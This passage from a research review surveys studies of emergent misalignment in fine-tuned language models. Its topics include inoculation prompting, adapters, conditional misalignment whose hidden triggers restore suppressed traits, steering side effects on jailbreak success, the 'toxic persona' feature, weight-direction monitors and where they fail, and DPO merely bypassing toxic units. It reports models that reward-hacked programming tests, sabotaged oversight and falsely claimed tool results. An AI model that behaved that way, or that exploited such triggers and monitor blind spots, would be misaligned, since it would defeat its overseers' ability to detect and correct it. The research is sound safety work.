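In the cipher setup, the first letter of each word moves forward seven places in the alphabet, the second moves eight, and so on, so the French word "chat" becomes "jpjd". Llama 3.1 70B could not write in this cipher when asked. The task data consisted entirely of French answers written in the cipher. Prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With any of the three adapter versions, the model learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher.

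The cipher was hard to learn even without protection. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the decoded French was close to zero after 5,000 examples and only a little above 0.20 after 50,000. The experiment therefore shows that adapters can block the early stages of learning a skill, but it doesn't show that they can block a skill the model would otherwise have mastered.

In the hate speech setup, the model refused the instruction and prompting failed again, but adapters suppressed the trait. Gemma 2 27B had not been trained to follow instructions, so the bad adapter might have learned to follow them as well as to flatter. Riché and colleagues therefore first trained a temporary adapter for following instructions and kept it attached while training the sycophantic one. In this setup, only the three adapter versions reduced sycophancy, and they did so only partly.

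### When the trait becomes conditional

An inoculated model may still have the unwanted trait but show it only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested it with other instructions. The model gave misaligned answers even when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That instruction did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

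An instruction with the opposite meaning can also bring the trait back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, then removing it for testing, cut the rate to 1% or less in seven of ten models. When they restored the instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also often brought the persona back.

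Other safety measures can hide misalignment in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When instructed to format its answers as Python strings, it gave misaligned answers 25% of the time.

The problem was smaller under conditions closer to those of MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models learned from their own outputs and reasoned before answering. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own false trivia answers, the inoculation instruction produced misalignment in 11.6% of responses, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Related instructions produced no misalignment. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers that included reasoning led to misalignment in 3.1% of responses,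 compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning.

How strongly a suppressed trait returns may depend more on a prompt's effect on the model's internal state than on the prompt's wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a trait returned more strongly when a prompt put the model in a state close to the one it had been in during training. Similarity between the two states predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

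Replacing the instruction with an invented token did not solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that misalignment on one set of questions rose from 0.21 by default to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine and 0.38 when it mentioned a sandbox.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) argues that part of inoculation prompting's apparent benefit comes from using different prompts in training and testing. In some experiments, an irrelevant training prompt also suppressed some of what the model had learned. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait too. Replacing a fixed prompt with thousands of rewordings usually restored the wanted trait, but in most setups it also brought back more of the unwanted one.

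However, a change of prompt cannot explain the whole effect. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, training with random sentences as the prompt left 97% of the evil behaviour in place, and steering with a random vector left 98%. Riché and Warncke also found setups where irrelevant prompts did not suppress the traits. They ran each condition only once.

A small set of clean examples can reduce the problem. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside 5% of their training data, all of it examples that showed only the wanted trait. They paired these examples with varied ordinary prompts, repeated them to make up a quarter of the training, and used the inoculation prompt for everything else. Across six setups, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts, and the models kept more of the wanted trait. Accidentally including bad examples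 in the clean set undid much of the benefit, but leaving clean examples among the inoculated ones did little harm.

Adapters offer a more direct solution, since users cannot reattach the discarded adapter by writing a prompt. Riché and colleagues tested three adapter setups with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, reused its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. After inoculation prompting, all four kinds of prompt could bring back the unwanted trait. Among the adapter setups, those that preserved more of the wanted trait had more hidden triggers. They found no new triggers with the basic adapter, a few weak ones with the gated version, and several clear ones with the version that also gates the task adapter, though these were weaker than those left by inoculation prompting.

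They also had an automated auditor search for other triggers in two of the setups. It held 20 conversations with each of several trained models, and the researchers kept the 50 most harmful prompts from each. These prompts did not make the models trained with the basic or gated adapter significantly more misaligned than the original. Riché and colleagues consider this weak evidence that triggers are absent or much rarer. If internal states matter more than wording, an untested prompt might still produce a state like the one the bad adapter produced.

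Direct requests could still bring out the trait after every method. They also brought it out after training on clean data, though less strongly, so fine-tuning itself may have weakened the models' refusals.

### What preventative steering does to refusals

A method that prevents a trait without reducing general ability can still change how a model responds to harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues studied this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026). They fine-tuned three models on data showing either hallucination (invented facts) or sycophancy, using steering strengths from 0 to 3. They then measured attack success, the share of harmful requests in HarmBench that get a harmful answer. The last column shows how strongly the model still expressed the trait at a strength of 3. Without steering, trait expression scores were between 89% and 100%.

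| Model and trait | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 | Trait, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

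Hallucination steering cut attack success by 39 to 85 percentage points, but most of the hallucination remained. Grant and colleagues had also found that steering reduced hallucination only slightly, from a score of 99.3 to 86.0 on Qwen2.5-7B. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the change in refusals.

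Much of this improvement may have come from the vector offsetting damage caused by the fine-tuning. Before steering, attack success was far higher in the models trained on hallucination data than in those trained on sycophancy data, which suggests that learning to invent facts had weakened their refusals.

Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, and their direction varied across safety tests. For Qwen2.5 14B, attack success on HarmBench did not change, and the score on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful answers, fell from 67% to 61% (lower is better). But the model complied with 59% of the unsafe requests in a third test, XSTest, up from 42%. For Llama, HarmBench results got worse while XSTest results improved.

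Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once and report no confidence intervals, so the small changes for sycophancy could be noise. The large drops for hallucination appeared in all three models and are less likely to be noise. The audit used only the unsafe requests in XSTest, not the harmless ones that sound dangerous, so it cannot show whether the steered models had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

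## What bad models show about how unwanted behaviour is represented

After being fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The suggestion had nothing to do with cars, so the training must have changed something more general inside the model. Researchers can look for that change by comparing a bad model with the original. If many kinds of misbehaviour share one internal direction, developers could monitor or suppress them together, rather than having to find a separate direction for each kind and possibly missing some.

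### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI made this comparison with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into simpler parts. At each token, it approximates the activations h as a sum:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature at that token. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features but could use only 64 at a time, a limit that encourages features people can interpret. Wang and colleagues trained it on activations from the pretrained version of GPT-4o, so the features describe what the model represented before anyone fine-tuned it to misbehave.

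They then gave 44 questions to GPT-4o and to nine versions fine-tuned on insecure code or blatantly wrong advice. They kept the 1,000 features whose average strength rose most in the bad models. A feature can strengthen without causing the misbehaviour, so they added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations and checked whether its answers became misaligned. They chose the ten features that had the strongest effect while leaving no more than a tenth of the answers incoherent. Subtracting these directions from the bad models' activations made those models less misaligned.

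Wang and colleagues call the most powerful of the ten the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary documents, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers strengthened it, GPT-4o answered like a comic villain and wished for unlimited control over everyone's lives. The feature also responds to jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. When one such prompt and one harmless prompt are picked at random, the feature is more active on the jailbreak about 96% of the time.

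Their explanation is that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and strengthening a bad one is an easy way to fit bad advice. To test this, they strengthened the feature in the original GPT-4o and measured the loss on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on all the wrong-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. Training on wrong advice therefore directly favours activating the feature. This may also be why preventative steering works, since it supplies a similar direction from outside during training.

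However, the toxic persona feature controls only some kinds of misbehaviour. Strengthening it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Several of the other ten features also concern sarcasm. In models trained on obviously wrong advice, a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active, and these models gave more absurd answers. Models trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement instead. The way a developer makes a model bad therefore affects which features show up in the comparison.

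The change in the toxic persona feature's strength perfectly separated aligned models from misaligned ones across the training domains that Wang and colleagues examined. When they mixed secure and insecure code, the feature became noticeably more active with only 5% insecure code, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until the share was much higher.

### What realignment leaves behind

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the misalignment in the version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it for only 35 steps of four examples each. With secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, all from a single ambiguous answer. With correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, the score fell to 0.5%.

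The toxic persona feature weakened along with the misalignment, but it did not return to its original level in the model retrained on health advice. That model also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from another domain mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading, while good data from the same domain undoes more of the original training. Even after 180 steps of retraining on secure code, some kinds of misbehaviour not counted in the main score had not fully returned to normal levels.

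Dubiński and colleagues found that a little misalignment remained even after much longer retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Those misaligned answers came from only two of the eight test questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt.

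### A direction in the weights

Fierro and Roger looked for a similar direction in the weights. To monitor a fine-tuned model, they compare its task vector τ with an "evil" direction w, obtained as in contrastive weight steering:

cosine similarity = (τ · w) / (‖τ‖ ‖w‖)

In a toy model with three weights, let w be (1, 2, 0). A fine-tune that moves the weights by (2, 1, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with w, and one that moves them by (2, −1, 2) has a similarity of zero. Real models have so many weights that two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so even a small positive value can be informative. The main test is whether fine-tunes on bad data score higher than fine-tunes on comparable control data.

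Fierro and Roger tried one evil direction built from answers to simple personality questions and another built from datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Apart from a few odd cases, similarity to these directions showed which models had trained on misalignment-inducing data. The personality questions make this result more convincing, because a direction built from them cannot succeed just by matching the subject of the bad datasets. The method worked better when they fine-tuned with LoRA adapters than when they fine-tuned all the weights.

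The monitor doesn't need a bad answer from the inspected model, although building w requires bad answers. It could therefore reveal a problem before any prompt brings it out, which might be hard for a monitor that reads activations. However, its output is a single number that may be unreliable, and Fierro and Roger say it is unclear how developers could act on it. They also expect the monitor to fail if a model reasons its way to harmful plans without training having strengthened a bad persona.

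### Steering vectors reproduce only part of the change

If one direction fully explained emergent misalignment, adding it to a normal model should reproduce the behaviour of a fine-tuned one. Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, partly reproduced that behaviour using vectors that were each trained on a single example. Dunefsky gave Qwen2.5-Coder-14B the beginning of a web server program and, without changing the model's weights, adjusted a vector added to its activations until the model was likely to continue with a particular piece of malicious code. Dunefsky made four such vectors, each for a different attack, and a fifth to stop the model from refusing.

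The vectors also changed answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model mentioned surveillance in 27 of 100 answers when steered with one of the vectors, and in none without steering. But many answers remained harmless. At higher steering strengths, the answers became less coherent and the misbehaviour narrower. The model wrote code and talked about hacking when asked about ruling the world.

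The four vectors also pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.37. These are much higher than chance would produce in a 5,120-dimensional space, but much lower than the 1 that identical directions would give. Another vector, which made the model answer "Killing all humans" to a question about passing the time, had a similarity of only 0.08 to 0.11 with the others. The model therefore seems to have several partly related directions that can each cause broad misbehaviour.

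Steering with vectors taken from fine-tuned models has a similar limit, because the strength needed to match a fine-tuned model's misalignment can leave the steered model less coherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that moderate strengths cause the most misalignment. At a strength of 1, answers scored 94 out of 100 for coherence but showed little misalignment. At a strength of 5, coherence fell to 4, and only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count. The layer also mattered, since the same method produced almost no misalignment in Qwen3.5-27B when applied at layers 24 and 25. The study finds that most of the harmful effect lies in a small number of dimensions, which fits the idea of a few related directions better than that of a single one.

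Steering a bad model back towards good behaviour also works only partly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering it with an honesty vector from the original model then raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to between 74.6% and 79.4%, higher than the original model's 56.3%. But between 20.8% and 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned. The honesty direction still worked after fine-tuning, but correcting honesty alone removed only about half of the misaligned answers.

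### Misalignment that depends on the training context

Conditional misalignment is further evidence against a single, always-active direction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a message about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the message mentioned a fishing trip instead. The harmless recipes may have taught it to behave differently in the two contexts.

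This does not require harmless examples. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three models only on harmful advice. Every training request told the model to put its answer between start and end tags. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with and without that instruction.

| Model | Medical advice, no tags | Medical advice, tags | Financial advice, no tags | Financial advice, tags |
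|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% | 16.3% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% | 13.8% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% | 6.3% | 32.5% |

After training on medical advice, almost all the misalignment depended on the instruction about tags. This dependence was weaker for financial advice, perhaps because ideas such as risk and return come up in many other contexts. The contrast with good behaviour could still have come from the models' earlier safety training, which the new examples never contradicted for prompts without tags.

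Saxena argues that the models respond to the instruction's meaning, because reworded versions also produced misalignment in 10.0% and 11.2% of Qwen's answers, compared with 21.8% for the original wording. But the reworded versions still named the same two tags. In another test, the training instruction asked for answers beginning "it looks like a duck", and variants about a duck that walks or quacks worked about as well. These phrases all share the word "duck" and much of their structure, so neither test clearly separates meaning from wording.

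Any monitor that reads activations on a fixed set of questions can miss context-bound misalignment. If none of the questions resembles the training data, the bad persona may stay inactive and the model will look normal. Comparing weights does not require a prompt, so it could in principle still reveal the change.

### Blocked or removed

A penalty on bad outputs might erase the mechanism that produces them, or it might only stop the model from using it. In an early study of this question, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Medium with DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations. The rejected continuations came from GPT-2 itself, after a toxicity classifier had been used to push its activations towards toxic text.

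Lee and colleagues looked for toxicity in units of GPT-2 that each have two vectors, a key k and a value v. A unit takes the current activations x and adds f(k · x) × v to them, where f is close to zero unless k · x is positive. Some value vectors made insults and swear words more likely. To find them, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2's activations, then looked for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the classifier's vector.

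DPO halved toxicity but left these vectors almost unchanged. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the activations so that they no longer matched the toxic units' keys well. If a toxic unit's k · x fell from 3 to 0.3 during training, the unit would now add little, but multiplying its key by ten would bring the product back to 3. Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven of the model's roughly 98,000 units by ten.

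| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Toxic direction subtracted from activations | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO, seven keys multiplied by ten | 0.458 | 23.3 |

All the toxicity came back, so the model had kept the ability to produce toxic text. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model had learned during DPO to bypass the toxic units. The bypass consisted of small, scattered changes, which they suspect DPO encourages by penalising movement away from the reference model.

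Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that the bypass is only a small part of what DPO does. They took four models before DPO and set the 256 most toxic units to the activity they had after it. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral 7B and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. DPO had changed nearly all the units slightly, and a little under half of them pushed towards toxicity more than before. Toxicity still fell because the changes that reduced it outweighed those that increased it. Some of the reduction came from stronger activity in units that push away from toxic text, so DPO was also promoting the opposite of toxicity.

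The two results are compatible. Multiplying seven keys by ten shows that the toxic units still work, but it does not show that DPO reduced toxicity by making them less active. Activating those units strongly enough could outweigh a correction spread over the rest of the network.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for traces of suppressed knowledge in newer models. They take a question about Harry Potter, replace the identifying names, and subtract the activations for the altered question from those for the original. The difference should contain mostly what the model associates with the subject. If the model knows the subject, the differences for many questions should point in similar directions. One of their measures averages the differences within groups of questions and compares the groups:

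scatter = 2 − 2 × (average cosine similarity between groups)

An average similarity of 0.8 gives a scatter of 0.4, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 1.8. In all ten models tested, scatter was lower for Harry Potter than for the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark, by 1.2 on average. Some of this gap may come from the choice of questions. The 100 TOFU questions cover at least five authors, so the differences measured on them might scatter even in a model that had learned about all five.

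Peleg and colleagues then used gradient ascent, DPO, NPO and RMU to make three models unlearn Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. Gradient ascent stopped Llama 3 8B from producing any of the expected text but barely changed the scatter. DPO also left most of the pattern in place. RMU, which scrambles activations directly, changed it more but did not erase it. They conclude that methods acting on outputs mostly suppress knowledge without deleting it.

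However, the facts may be unrecoverable even when the pattern survives. Gradient ascent left the pattern in Llama 3 8B nearly intact, yet it was the only method that consistently brought an attack based on activation steering close to chance in all three models. An attack that put related text in the prompt recovered almost nothing from any model. More scattered activations correlated with less recovery through the prompt but more through steering. The pattern shows that a model still distinguishes the subject from others, which is weaker evidence than a recovered fact or the return of toxicity in GPT-2.

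### Misbehaviour that people can recognise

Fierro and Roger raise the concern that weight directions may capture only misbehaviour people can detect, and the same concern applies to the toxic persona. In the OpenAI experiments, researchers kept a feature only if strengthening it produced answers that a grader marked as misaligned. They would have discarded a feature that made the model mislead people in ways the grader could not detect, because it would have scored zero. Finding the toxic persona therefore shows that blatant misbehaviour has a recognisable representation, but gives little evidence about whether subtle misbehaviour shares it.

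Wang and colleagues partly tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. The model scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, but it more often claimed results from tools it could not use and more often sabotaged oversight. The toxic persona feature still worked as a warning sign for this subtler problem, because it was more active than in a comparable model that did not cheat, though less active than in the models trained on bad advice.

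Strengthening the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o increased sabotage and invented facts, but not false claims about tools. Strengthening a different feature, most active in conversations where one character deceives another, did increase those claims. Suppressing only the toxic persona feature might therefore leave this kind of dishonesty in place.

The feature may also partly reflect how researchers make bad models. It barely responded when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written vulnerable code and wrong maths answers. Those models gave misaligned answers mainly when they had also become incoherent, so the researchers suspect their misalignment has a different cause. An AI-written dataset of consistently bad advice may suggest a malicious character more strongly than ordinary human mistakes do.

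Wang and colleagues point out that their search was easy for other reasons too: they already knew what the misbehaviour was, they had questions that brought it out, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. They repeated the first step without the test questions, ranking features only by how much they rose on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature came 58th, so someone reading through the top 100 could find it. They would still have to recognise it as a problem, which is easy when, as here, the feature's main examples are quotations from villains.
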